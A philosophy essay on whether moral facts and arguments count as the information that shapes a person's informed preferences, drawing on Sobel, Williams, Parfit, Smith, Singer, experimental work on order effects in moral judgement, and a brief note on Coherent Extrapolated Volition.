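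If liking is what counts, false beliefs are a problem because they lead people to want things they will not like. But Jian describes a pregnant woman who sincerely commits herself to full-time motherhood, whatever it turns out to be like. She is wrong about what it involves and will not enjoy it. Jian doubts that this cancels any reason her commitment gives her, since the commitment was never conditional on her enjoying it. She has in effect said that she wants motherhood whatever it is like, which counts against the reply a defender of Sobel could make, that she does not want it as it actually is.

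Jian therefore looks for a different fault in misinformed desires. In the late sixteenth century, European explorers set out to find El Dorado, a golden kingdom in South America. They may have had an accurate idea of what finding it would be like, and they would presumably have been delighted to find it, but their desire was defective because the kingdom did not exist. Jian argues that a belief aims at truth and that a desire, in so far as it moves us to act, aims at bringing about its object. An intrinsic desire that is not even minimally feasible fails by this standard, and so cannot give anyone a reason. This modestly limits what people may rationally want, so Humeans who reject misinformed desires cannot be as neutral about ends as they claim.

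How much the rule excludes depends on exactly what a person wants. The drinker's desire is infeasible if he wants the gin in this glass, because the glass contains petrol, but feasible if he wants any gin within reach and there is a bottle of it nearby. The desire of the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart may also be feasible. She can marry him if he is willing, and her desire is infeasible only if she wants a happy marriage to him. So Jian's proposal leaves in place many desires that full-information theorists hoped to exclude.

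Jian thinks that theories based on liking best explain a person's well-being, while theories based on motivation best explain reasons for action. But Parfit and T. M. Scanlon argue that reasons based on liking are really objective reasons, given by facts about what we would enjoy. If they are right, Sobel's answer works best for the kind of subjectivism closest to realism.

### What Ana's messages tell her

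For a realist, the report on the sows' stalls informs Ana because it reveals suffering, and suffering is a reason not to buy pork. It would be odd to give her the report for that reason but not tell her that the suffering counts against the purchase. Yet this omission is less serious than it might seem on Parfit's realism, because he is inclined to think that a thing's being bad is not a further reason to avoid it, beyond the features that make it bad. If wrongness works the same way, the argument gives Ana no reason that the report had not already given her. She may still learn something from it, since Parfit holds that truths about reasons are normative truths that no description of the stalls can express.

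Sobel's explanation separates the report from the argument less securely than it seems to. The report describes what buying pork involves, and the argument's principle about suffering and small pleasures seems to add nothing to that description. But Sobel describes the purpose of information in two ways. Sometimes he speaks of what an option would be like as part of a person's life. This excludes wrongness, which Ana can't taste, but it may also exclude the stalls, since pork can taste the same to her whether or not she knows about them. Elsewhere he speaks of the option's "true nature". This includes the stalls, but a moral realist will say that being wrong is also part of the true nature of buying pork. To exclude wrongness, a subjectivist needs a further argument that there is no such fact, or that it has no bearing on Ana's good.

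Jian's test may exclude even the report. If Ana wants pork from a pig that lived in a farmyard, and the shops sell none, the report shows that she cannot have what she wants. But if she just wants pork, she can have it, and neither the report nor the argument reveals a defect in her desire.

The friend's verdict might help Ana on either a realist or a subjectivist view. A realist can treat the friend the way Enoch treats the watch, as a guide to a fact that does not depend on the friend's opinion. A subjectivist can treat the friend like a local who recommends a restaurant. If the friend has seen the stalls and usually reacts to things as Ana does, the verdict is some evidence of what Ana would want if she saw them too.

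Information might also matter because people want to be informed. Williams defended his own appeal to information by saying that any rational deliberator has a general interest in being "factually informed", though Sobel has criticised this defence. *On the limits of idealized values* takes the related view that a person's hypothetical selves have authority only if the person chooses to grant it. What counts as information for Ana would then depend on which standards she wants her choices to meet. If she wants to avoid doing wrong as well as making factual mistakes, she has a reason to hear the moral argument, but this account gives her no such reason if she doesn't care about doing wrong.

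## Can a person have a moral reason that nothing in their motives supports?

Suppose Ana knows all about the stalls and doesn't care about animals or about avoiding wrongdoing. Many people would still say she has a reason not to buy pork, because buying it causes suffering. Bernard Williams would have denied this, because he defended reasons internalism, the view that a person has a reason to act only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could lead them to act that way. Reasons externalists think a person can have a reason even if no amount of sound deliberation would lead them to act on it. If Williams was right, this Ana has no overlooked reason that she could learn about from a moral argument.

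### What sound deliberation can do

Williams (1995), in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, calls a person's actual desires, evaluations, attitudes and projects their motivational set, or S. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if they could reach the conclusion to do it by a "sound deliberative route" from S. He offers this as at least a necessary condition.

S includes much more than appetites. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams adds personal loyalties and patterns of emotional reaction, and he hopes that people's projects are not all selfish. If Ana winces when a neighbour kicks his dog, that reaction belongs to her S, and she can deliberate from it.

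Deliberation also involves more than finding means to ends. A person may look for the cheapest or most pleasant way to get something she wants. She may find that she can satisfy two competing desires by acting on one now and the other later. If she cannot satisfy both, she may consider which matters more to her, and Williams adds that she need not measure them in a common unit. She may also have to work out what would count as getting what she wants, such as what would make an evening entertaining. Imagining something more fully may also make her start or stop wanting it.

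Deliberation can therefore add desires to S or remove them, and Williams allows that persuasion by others can prompt a person to imagine things more fully. So a film shot inside the stalls, or an argument that involves comparing a sow with a dog, could be part of a sound route for Ana.

Williams sees "no fixed boundaries" between deliberating rationally and being inspired or converted, so it is often unclear what a person has reason to do. He thinks a good theory should preserve this unclarity. But suppose a man needs medicine and has no interest in taking it. If his indifference rests on no false belief, and no deliberation could change it, Williams holds that he has no internal reason to take the medicine. Williams adds that we seldom know this much about anyone. People who tell the man he has a reason may be assuming that at some level he wants to be well.

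### Owen Wingrave and the army

Williams takes his main example of an external reason from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motives could lead him by deliberation to enlist. His family would still say he has a reason to enlist even if they knew this.

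Williams argues that a reason must be something a person could act on, and that if they did, it would help explain the action. The family tradition cannot by itself explain why Owen enlists, since his family think it gives him a reason even when it does not move him. His coming to believe that the tradition is a reason might explain why he enlists. A stirring speech could produce that belief, but an externalist needs Owen to acquire it by considering the matter correctly. Williams takes this to mean that rational deliberation would give Owen the new motive whatever motives he started with. But Owen has no existing motive from which deliberation could lead to the new one. If he had, his reason to enlist would already have been internal.

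Williams still lets us criticise people who have no internal reason to do what we want. We can call them cruel or selfish, or say that things would be nicer if these people were different. But he objects to calling them irrational, which he considers "bluff" when the speaker no longer claims that their motives support the action.

Philosophers have found this argument surprisingly weak. Finlay (2009) explains in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* that most readers think Williams starts from the premise that a person's reasons must be able to motivate them. If this means that the reasons would motivate a fully rational person, an externalist can reply that a fully rational Ana would have motives that the actual Ana lacks. If it means that they would motivate her once she had corrected her mistakes of fact and reasoning, it is not obvious why an externalist should accept the premise.

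Finlay thinks that Williams was instead explaining what the word "reason" means. On this reading, believing that a fact is a reason for you to act means believing that it explains why you would be motivated to act if you deliberated soundly. For example, the fact that a glass contains gin is a reason to drink from it if that fact explains why you would drink after deliberating soundly. Owen's family would then be claiming, falsely, that the tradition explains why Owen would enlist if he deliberated soundly.

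This reading fits Williams's later remark that a statement about someone's reasons is partly about their psychology. It also makes some facts about reasons easier to count as information. Finlay takes sound deliberation to be fully imaginative and valid thought from error-free beliefs. If it is nothing more, "Ana has a reason not to buy pork" is a claim about how Ana would respond to such thinking, and a full-information theorist could tell her so without adding a value judgement. An externalist will object that this is no longer a claim about what Ana has reason to do. Sobel reports in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* that Derek Parfit sometimes suggested that theories like Williams's are disguised tautologies rather than substantive claims about what people have reason to do.

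### Why correct the facts but not the morals?

Williams lets us correct a person's facts and reasoning before asking what they would be motivated to do. He expected people to ask why we may not add moral considerations too. His answer, which Sobel (2001) quotes in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, is that every rational deliberator already has in S an interest in being correctly informed. Telling Ana about the stalls serves that interest, but giving her a concern for sows that she could not reach from her own motives would add something from outside them. Williams allowed that someone might show that rational deliberation includes moral constraints, but insisted that they would have to argue for this conclusion and could not have it "for nothing".

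Sobel objects that Williams seems to assume, without argument, that every rational deliberator has an interest in being informed. Even if they all do, Sobel thinks this would show only that everyone has a reason to become informed, not that being informed is part of sound deliberation. If every rational person wanted to look at great paintings, they could still deliberate soundly without looking at any. Sobel agrees with Williams that sound deliberation requires true beliefs and does not require moral motives, but he thinks subjectivists need to defend this on other grounds.

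Finlay's reading suggests a better defence. People usually tell others about their reasons in order to influence them. Telling an amoralist that she would do the right thing if she cared about morality puts no pressure on her, but telling her that she would do it if she had the facts right appeals to something we can assume anyone trying to decide values. This would explain why claims about reasons refer to correct facts and not to moral concern. But we also discuss the reasons of dead people, whom we cannot influence. And Finlay notes that Williams allowed for rare cases in which a person has a special interest in not being fully informed. A meat-eater who would rather not hear about the stalls might claim to have such an interest.

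In *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, Lillehammer (2000) argues that internalists cannot give a satisfactory account of sound deliberation. If a person's desires set the standard for it, he could adopt a principle that nobody can apply, such as acting only on false beliefs. To follow it, he would need true beliefs about which of his beliefs were false. Deliberation also cannot count as sound just because it satisfies his desires, because a blunder may happen to get him what he wants. So the standard must hold whatever he desires. Since deliberating is something people do, Lillehammer concludes that if there is a right way to do it whatever they desire, they have at least one external reason.

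An internalist can resist the last step. A standard can define what counts as sound deliberation without giving anyone a reason to deliberate soundly, just as the rules of logic define what counts as a proof without giving a bored student a reason to write one. Sobel similarly thinks that a person's reasons depend on their desires but that the standard for deliberation does not. This view avoids the contradiction, but it does not answer David Enoch's question of why deliberation that meets the standard should have any authority over what a person wants now.

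Lillehammer also describes a man so unimaginative that he cannot grasp how his acts affect other people. He would be moved if he could, but it would take something like therapy for him to grasp it. If his reasons depend on deliberation he can actually carry out, he has no reason to treat people better. An internalist can avoid this result by asking what an imaginative version of him would want him to do, much as Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie.

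Sobel thinks that taking this adviser seriously means giving up Williams's condition. He imagines a peculiar taste that people are glad to have tried once but never want again. Someone who has not tried it may have a reason to do so, but only a person who has tried it can appreciate what makes it worth trying, and they no longer have that reason. This informed person can recommend the taste to others without being moved to try it again. Likewise, Ana may have a reason to read the report on the stalls, though a fully informed Ana would have none.

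### Conversion and the power of reason

In *Might there be external reasons?*, John McDowell takes up Williams's question and defends the possibility of reasons that nothing in a person's motives supports. He rejects the assumption that a person can come to see a reason properly only by deliberating from existing motives. A person may need something like a conversion to see a reason that was there all along. According to Finlay, McDowell prefers to compare people with someone virtuous, not merely someone rational. So if Ana is indifferent to the sows, he can grant that she reasons perfectly well and still say that she fails to see something.

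Williams conceded to McDowell that he had been wrong to make "irrational" the crucial word. But he still thought that a statement about a person's reasons should be about that person in particular, and not just a general judgement applied to them. The statement that a virtuous person would avoid pork is about virtuous people. If Ana could become like them only by acquiring entirely new concerns, Williams would ask why their reason should also be hers.

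McDowell could answer that the reason is Ana's because she is the one buying the pork. It is harder to distinguish a conversion that reveals a reason from one that only gives a person a new motive. If Owen's family wore him down until he longed to enlist, they could say that he had finally recognized a reason he already had. To show that they were wrong, McDowell would need to show that family tradition was not a reason for Owen to enlist, which is what the family dispute. Williams has less need to settle that question, because he can point out that nothing in Owen's original S led to enlisting. But he also placed conversion and rational thought on one continuum, so he might count Ana's change of heart as deliberation if it began with her sympathy for dogs.

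Christine Korsgaard thinks that internalism by itself rules out much less than Williams supposed. In *Skepticism about practical reason* (Korsgaard 1996, first published in 1986), she distinguishes doubt that rational principles can tell us what to do from doubt that reason can motivate us to do it. She argues that the second doubt has no force without the first. Suppose reason alone established that nobody should cause serious suffering for a small pleasure. If Ana could follow the reasoning and be motivated by its conclusion, her S would already include the capacity to be motivated in this way. The reason would then be internal, even if she had never cared about an animal. To exclude such reasons, Williams would first have to show that reason alone establishes no such principle.

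As Finlay reports, Williams said he had no basic disagreement with Korsgaard on this point, and he thought Immanuel Kant also believed only in internal reasons. This concession is important because internalism implies that the indifferent Ana has no moral reason to avoid pork only if we add that sound reasoning alone could not lead her to one. Williams thought the burden of proof was on anyone who believed it could, while Korsgaard thinks the sceptic owes an argument too.

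### Parfit's future agony

Critics of desire-based theories often say that people have reasons to be moral whether they want to be or not. Many defenders of these theories are willing to deny this, so Parfit chose a case where a reason is harder to deny. He imagined knowing that some future event would cause him agony and, even after ideal deliberation, having no desire now to avoid it. Theories that base reasons on what a person wants after such deliberation imply that he would have no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit thought he obviously would have one, and concluded that these theories are false.

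Parfit chose future agony as his example because he thought a sensation counts as agony only if the person having it intensely dislikes it. So someone in agony now already wants it to stop, but may not care about next week's agony. A vivid idea of what it will be like would usually make people care, but Sobel grants that it might not always.

Sobel answers with the principle that if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help your later self get it. The person in Parfit's case will want the agony to stop, so he now has a reason to prevent it. Parfit held that subjectivists could set rules for how people deliberate, but could not require them to want particular things. Sobel replies that his principle only requires people to take account of what they will later want, without specifying which things are worth wanting in the first place. Subjectivists already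 accept some limits on the results of deliberation. For example, they can require someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa to prefer tea to cocoa. If Parfit still insisted that the principle was not subjectivist, Sobel would stop calling his view subjectivist but would continue to hold it.

This reply seems right about agony, but the principle needs more work. Suppose a kind man knows that he will become vicious and want to torture people. It would be strange if he had a reason now to help his later self torture them. Sobel calls such cases difficult and admits that his principle is a vague placeholder for a more detailed one.

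Michael Smith argued that it would be arbitrary to care about all future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday, and that ideal deliberation would remove such distinctions. Parfit answered that the distinction is arbitrary only because the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday gives us no reason to care less about it, whereas the fact that it is milder does. He thought subjectivists could not appeal to such facts about reasons.

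Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, therefore tries to derive a desire to avoid agony from what it is to be rational. A fully rational person, he says, makes full use of two capacities, one for believing things for good reasons and one for realising their desires. These capacities can conflict, as when wishful thinking makes a person believe what they want to be true. Smith argues that they fit together only in someone who wants to protect both, now and in the future. Since agony undermines both, such a person would want to avoid future agony. Parfit said that subjectivist theories require people to want almost nothing in particular for its own sake. Smith replies that Parfit overlooked the difference between what a theory assumes at the start and what follows from it.

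If Smith's argument works, people also have reasons to care about others. He thinks a fully coherent person would also want everyone else to have these capacities and be free to use them. But this step needs more support than he gives in the paper. Wishful thinking does seem incoherent, because a person's desires are distorting their own beliefs. It is harder to find incoherence in someone who keeps their own beliefs and desires in good order and is indifferent to everyone else's. Sobel's principle doesn't support this step, since it concerns only a person's own later reasons. Ana will never feel the sows' agony, so she may have no later desire to stop it.

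### Ana with and without concern for animals

Suppose Ana likes pork but cannot bear to see a dog locked in a hot car. An argument that serious suffering matters more than a small pleasure may lead her to feel the same about sows kept in stalls. On Williams's account, this can be sound deliberation, because she is imagining the stalls more fully and working out what her own concern involves. If that deliberation would turn her against buying pork, she had a reason not to buy it before she heard the argument. The reason need not be decisive, since Williams allows that people can have stronger reasons on the other side. But if informed preferences are what sound deliberation produces, the argument belongs in the process of finding out what she would want.

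Now suppose Ana has no concern for animals, and the film of the stalls does not move her. An internalist should still consider whether the argument could start from another motive, since she may care about being fair or about being able to justify herself to her friend. If the argument would not engage anything in her S even after sound deliberation, an internalist will say that it shows her no reason to give up pork. Her friend could still call her callous, but haranguing her until she gave it up would not make her new preference any better informed than the old one.

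For an externalist, this Ana may know every non-normative fact, make no errors in reasoning, and still fail to recognize a reason she has. If only non-normative facts count as information, her informed preference would conflict with her reasons. But externalists can disagree about whether more information would help her. On Parfit's view, someone could tell her that the suffering counts against buying pork. On McDowell's view, hearing this may not be enough, and she may need to learn to see the suffering differently.

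Internalists can sometimes count a moral fact as information too. Suppose Ana doesn't care about animals but wants to avoid doing wrong, and she buys pork only because she believes it is permissible. If moral beliefs can be false in the way the petrol drinker's belief was, and Ana's belief is false, she has an internal reason to stop buying pork.

The friend's bare verdict is a less direct case. Williams says that people sometimes act because they trust someone who says there is a reason, without knowing what it is. He treats such cases as secondary to acting on a particular consideration. Ana could rely on her friend in this way if she cares about dogs, since something about pork would move her if she thought about it. But nothing about pork would move her if she had no concern for animals and no other relevant motive. Her friend could then be right that eating pork is wrong but, if Williams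 is correct, mistaken in thinking that Ana has a reason to avoid it.

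## Is a moral argument new information or better reasoning?

A person with an informed preference has the relevant information and makes no errors in using it. So a theorist who doesn't count moral facts as information might still accept moral arguments as corrections to a person's reasoning. Tyndal's *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities* splits idealisation into an information component and a rationality component, and puts whatever a person could infer from what they already know under rationality. If Ana's own beliefs already imply that buying pork is wrong, a friend who shows her this is improving her reasoning rather than giving her new information.

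A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from a valid moral argument. In a valid argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, so a perfect reasoner who accepts the premises has already drawn the conclusion, and one who denies the conclusion has already rejected a premise. Ordinary people can miss what follows from things they already know. A chess player, for example, can know all the rules and see every piece on the board but still miss a checkmate three moves away until someone points it out.

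### The child in the pond

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) contains the best-known moral argument that seems to work in this way. A man passing a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He can wade in and pull the child out, though he will get his clothes muddy. Nearly everyone thinks he ought to do it. Singer offers a principle that explains why, and then applies the principle to famine relief. Suppose Martin would certainly rescue the child but has never given money to an aid charity. Applied to him, the argument runs roughly as follows:

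1. If Martin can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, he ought to do it.
2. A child's death from hunger or disease is very bad.
3. By giving to an aid charity, Martin can prevent such a death without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
4. So Martin ought to give.

Singer uses the pond example, which is not in these four lines, to win agreement to the first line. The example cannot prove that line, because the duty to rescue the child follows from Singer's principle and equally well from a narrower rule that we must rescue people in front of us when nobody else will.

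Martin may still learn several things from the argument. One is that a donation of a certain size can be expected to save a life, a non-normative fact that even Brandt would have let Martin dwell on. The pond example makes such a death vivid, as imagining the malaria deaths did for Denny, the would-be piano buyer. Martin may also learn from it a non-normative fact about himself, for instance that he would despise anyone who let a child drown to save a pair of trousers.

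The argument also puts him under pressure to be consistent, since he cannot accept the first three lines and deny the fourth. But he can restore consistency by giving up any one of these four opinions, and logic does not favour one over another. He might start giving, or decide that the charity is useless or that the principle asks too much. A callous enough man could drop both the principle and the duty to rescue the drowning child.

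Singer's defenders will tell Martin to treat like cases alike. Martin may reply that the cases differ, because the child in the pond is close by and nobody else is there to help. Singer argued that neither distance nor the number of other people who could help makes a moral difference. Singer may well be right, but disagreeing with him is not a mistake in logic.

Martin, like Ana, may already have held the principle without putting it into words, or it may be new to him. It can be hard to tell which, because most people's commitments are not that definite. Still, a theorist who allows only non-normative facts and good reasoning can admit most of what Singer offers and most of the argument Ana received about pork. The dispute is over principles the person did not already hold.

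### Good information, badly used

Full-information theorists have said much more about what the informed person knows than about how that person should think. Sobel (2007), in *Practical Reasons and Mistakes of Practical Rationality*, takes up this complaint on behalf of subjectivists. Railton required his adviser to be free of "cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality". Sobel takes the first phrase to mean having accurate beliefs, and thinks the second applies only once a person's ends are settled. On this reading, neither phrase covers mistakes in getting from true beliefs to ends. Hume sometimes suggested that once a person's beliefs were right, nothing else would need correcting. Williams listed forms of deliberation, but Sobel points out that he named them without giving details, and that several of the failures Williams had in mind, such as failing to imagine an option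 properly, may just be ways of not knowing the facts.

Richard Arneson supposes that learning everything about grapes would set off a chemical process in his brain and make him want, above all else, to count blades of grass on courthouse lawns. A simple informed-desire theory implies that counting grass would then be good for him. A subjectivist will want to say that something went wrong in his head, but cannot justify this by saying that counting grass is a worthless way to live.

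Christine Korsgaard made a broader objection in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). She used Thomas Nagel's example of a man conditioned so that whenever he wants a drink and believes he is looking at a pencil sharpener, he wants to put a coin in it. His belief and desire reliably produce an action, but the action is mad. Conditioning him to use a drinks machine instead would make his behaviour sensible without making him any more rational. Korsgaard concluded that Humeans can explain how reasoning moves people but not how it guides them, because people can fail to follow a guide and the Humean account does not allow for such a failure.

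Sobel thinks this is plainly too strong. Every item on Williams's list is something a deliberator could fail to do. A weak-willed woman who knows what matters most to her and chooses something else has also failed by Humean standards, but her failure does not change her reasons, since a subjectivist bases them on her concerns, not her choices. Sobel answers the grape example by distinguishing standards for how a desire arises from standards for what it is a desire for. Subjectivists can use the first kind, for example by requiring that a desire come from appreciating its object, which rules out a craving for grass-counting that came from thinking about grapes. He admits that nobody, including the critics of subjectivism, has worked out the notion of relevance this requires.

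This answers Korsgaard, but it does less to settle the status of moral arguments. Suppose Martin thinks about Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond and then wants to give to charity. Rescuing the child and giving to charity are different acts, but Singer thinks they are alike in the way that matters. Martin's sceptical brother thinks Martin has been swept along by a sad story. Singer and the brother disagree about which similarities are relevant, and a purely procedural standard would have to decide between them without taking a side on the moral question.

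A similar problem arises in Sobel's example of a woman who does not want a vote because she was brought up to believe she is unworthy of one. He replies that such upbringings usually involve many factual errors, which idealisation would remove, and that she would also learn about the full variety of lives open to her. But her belief that she is unworthy is itself normative. Learning the facts about people like her might change it. If it did not, a theorist who allowed only non-normative corrections would have to leave it in place. Sobel accepts that a terrible upbringing can sometimes change what a person has reason to do.

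### Smith's demand for system

Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) expands Williams's account of sound deliberation. Smith thought a fully rational person must also be free of depression and apathy, and must care whether her desires, taken together, are coherent and justified.

With this addition, Singer's argument can count as reasoning about desires. Martin wants to save any child he finds drowning, and he wants his neighbour's children to be safe. A general desire that children not die would unify these desires and extend to children he will never meet. On Smith's account, being rational includes moving from scattered desires towards more general and unified ones, so a person can acquire such a general desire without learning a new fact.

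One objection is that Smith has brought in a value and called it reasoning. Martin can satisfy all of his desires without conflict, so it is not obvious why he would be more rational if they were more unified. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, argues that rational deliberation does not have to include making our desires systematically justifiable. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, replies that we do revise our moral principles to make them more general and unified, and that Parfit's criticisms show at most that some intrinsic desires are exempt. This reply is reasonable when addressed to someone who thinks he helps children on principle, but it has less force against a man who helps his neighbours because he is fond of them. Unity also does not favour Singer in particular, since a general desire to help whoever is in front of him would also unify Martin's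 desires.

Smith went further and held that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, whatever desires they started with. He allowed for differences in taste by treating a taste as part of a person's circumstances, so two rational people could agree that whoever likes chocolate ice cream should have chocolate. Sobel thinks this deals neatly with tastes but finds the rest of the claim hard to believe. Allan Gibbard had pointed out that he would be willing to eat spinach if he came to like it, but would not want himself to be cruel even if he came to want that. For Smith to be right, rational people would have to agree about which of their preferences are like the one about spinach and which are like the one about cruelty. They would also have to share all their ideals, including personal ones such as always dressing well. Smith also held that without convergence nobody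 would have any reasons at all, which implies that a single dissenter could leave everyone else with no reason to avoid pain.

Smith's evidence for convergence is that moral argument has tended to produce agreement. Sobel replies that much of this agreement arose because people argued from false premises, shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing from the start, or were in no position to object. Smith needs cases where people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic, and he does not supply them.

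In 2024 Smith conceded that his argument for convergence had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, and Shcanlon adopts a morality of duties based on what people could justify to one another. Smith could not say which of them reasoned badly without saying whose premises deserved belief, and he could not do that without first saying what is desirable. In 1994 he had blamed such disagreements on group-think and intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he could not identify either fault without assuming the right answers.

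Smith now tries to derive concern for others from what it is to be an agent, as he did in his reply to Parfit, but with a new argument about robustness. He says an ideal agent would do what she has most reason to do in a wide range of circumstances and not by luck. Other people can get in her way, so her success is more robust if everyone wants to help others and not to interfere with them. Smith therefore builds these desires into the ideal. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) uses this approach to derive two moral principles that people must weigh against each other. But the robustness of Ana's success would depend mostly on other people's restraint towards her, which she could enjoy without showing any restraint herself.

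### Rawls and Shemmer on what reflection may change

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method that explicitly uses moral judgements. A person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Martin might begin with his judgement about the pond, try Singer's principle, find that it requires him to give away most of his income, and then revise either the principle or his view of what he owes. Rawls noted that the result depends on whether the person considers only principles close to their present views or every plausible principle together with the philosophical arguments for it. The second version requires Martin to consider Singer's argument, whether or not it counts as information. However, Rawls used this method to justify principles of justice, not to define what is good for Martin, and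 he did not assume that everyone would reach the same equilibrium.

Shemmer reaches a much stricter view by asking what Railton's adviser could reasonably want for the person he advises. The adviser should respect the person's autonomy, so he should recommend only desires that he could justify to that person, or at least to someone the person has good reason to trust. The adviser can easily justify advice not to drink petrol. But suppose he has converted to a religion, and his information permitted the conversion but did not require it. He may be delighted with his new life, but he can't give the unconverted man a reason to follow him.

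In Martin's case, this test would admit an argument that starts from aims he already has and exclude a change of heart that he could not now understand. That is close to the distinction between better reasoning and a new principle. Shemmer also raises a difficulty for the test. He imagines a man who hates homosexuals, and whose informed self has lost his prejudice after two weeks stranded on an island with a gay companion. Most of us think the man would be better off if he changed too. But nothing his informed self could tell him would give him grounds to change, because he would conclude that the island had driven his informed self mad. Shemmer leaves it open whether we should reject the theory or our intuition about the case.

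### Would careful reasoners end up in the same place?

Even one person might reason well and reach different conclusions depending on what he hears first. Suppose Martin hears about the pond first and accepts Singer's principle. When he later learns that it could require him to give until he is nearly as poor as the people he helps, he reluctantly keeps it. Now suppose he hears about that sacrifice first. He decides that no sound principle could demand so much, and when he comes to the pond he explains his duty by the narrower rule about people in front of us. He accepts different principles in the two cases, though in both he has heard everything and his views are consistent.

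In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If being fully informed means having read everything, he has to read it. He would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. If there were an independent truth about what he should value, we could ask which description was correct. Subjectivists hold that there is none, so they need some other way to choose between procedures for idealizing values.

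Carlsmith considers several ways to choose a procedure for idealising someone's preferences. We could look for one that is best whatever the person thinks of it, but if it requires more than facts, such as empathy, simplicity or a cool head, we are making value judgements. We could use the procedure the person now favours, but people can be as torn about how to reflect as they are about what to want, and this assumes their present opinion about reflection can't be wrong. Or we could use the procedure their ideal self would favour, but we would need to know which ideal self to ask, and a brainwashed man may approve of brainwashing. Carlsmith still doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, and where nearly all of them agree, he thinks their advice may be worth taking. Tyndal reports a similar conclusion from the political philosopher Gerald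 Gaus, who argued that full rationality doesn't guarantee that people will agree, or that any one person will reach a definite answer.

Experiments suggest that the order in which people see moral cases affects their judgements, even if they are professional philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to rate ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In one case, someone flips a switch that diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In another, someone pushes a hiker into its path. Among respondents who saw this pair, 24%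 rated the two acts the same when the switch case came first, compared with 45% when the push came first. Order shifted the philosophers' ratings about as much as the other respondents'.

Instead of the push, some participants saw a case in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated their two cases the same when the switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, so it does not show that order affects ethicists more than their colleagues, but it gives no sign that order affects them less.

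Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether wording made a difference. Respondents chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people in danger and a gamble that might save all of them or none. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options described how many would die, compared with 32% when equivalent options described how many would be saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of all participants to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing the case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order and the wording affected them no less.

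The evidence about general principles is weaker. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases seemed to change how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, the view that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. After one order 62% accepted it, and after the other 46% did. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, and the difference was no longer significant. The effect on judgements about cases has held up better, and *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed it.

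Spending a minute or two on a questionnaire is far from ideal reasoning, and the order of the cases might not affect someone who could hold them all in mind at once. She would still have to decide whether to judge the switch as harshly as the push or to judge them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman observe that people tend to adjust their verdict on the switch to match whichever case they saw before it. If so, some of the order effect may come from people trying to be consistent, which Singer's argument also requires of Martin.

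The question of how to improve someone's reasoning entered AI alignment with Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He did not assume that everyone's improved wishes would agree, and wanted the AI to act where they converged. The formula does not settle whether knowing more includes knowing what is right. It also leaves open what counts as thinking well, since someone who reasons a thousand times faster still meets the arguments in a particular order. Suppose an AI system applied the same idea to Ana alone, and found that she would give up pork after hearing the arguments in some orders and keep eating it after hearing them in others. Her improved wishes would not converge, so the system would have no instruction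 about whether to serve her pork.

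## What would a moral fact be, if it were information?

Whether knowing more can include knowing what is right depends partly on what it is to learn something. On the usual model, people learn by ruling out ways the world might be. In 1952 the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap turned this idea into a measure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains. They started from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, and took the content of a sentence to be the set of worlds in which it is false. If p(s) is the probability that a sentence s is true, before any evidence comes in, then the information in s, measured in bits, is:

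*inf(s) = log₂(1/p(s))*

Suppose Ana knows only that the sows on a certain farm live in stalls or in groups, on straw or on concrete, and with or without windows. That leaves eight possible worlds, which she treats as equally likely. If she learns that the sows live in stalls, she can rule out four worlds and has gained one bit of information. If she learns all three facts, only one world is left and she has gained three bits.

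### Truths that rule nothing out

Whether it is wrong to buy pork from this farm may depend on how the farmer treats the sows, so it could be wrong in some worlds and not in others. But if it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a small pleasure, most philosophers think this basic principle holds in every possible world, since they cannot see what would make it hold in one and fail in another. Its probability is then 1, and log₂ 1 is 0, so Ana would gain no information by learning it. If she already knew every non-normative fact, she would have only one world left, so she would gain no information from a verdict about this farm either.

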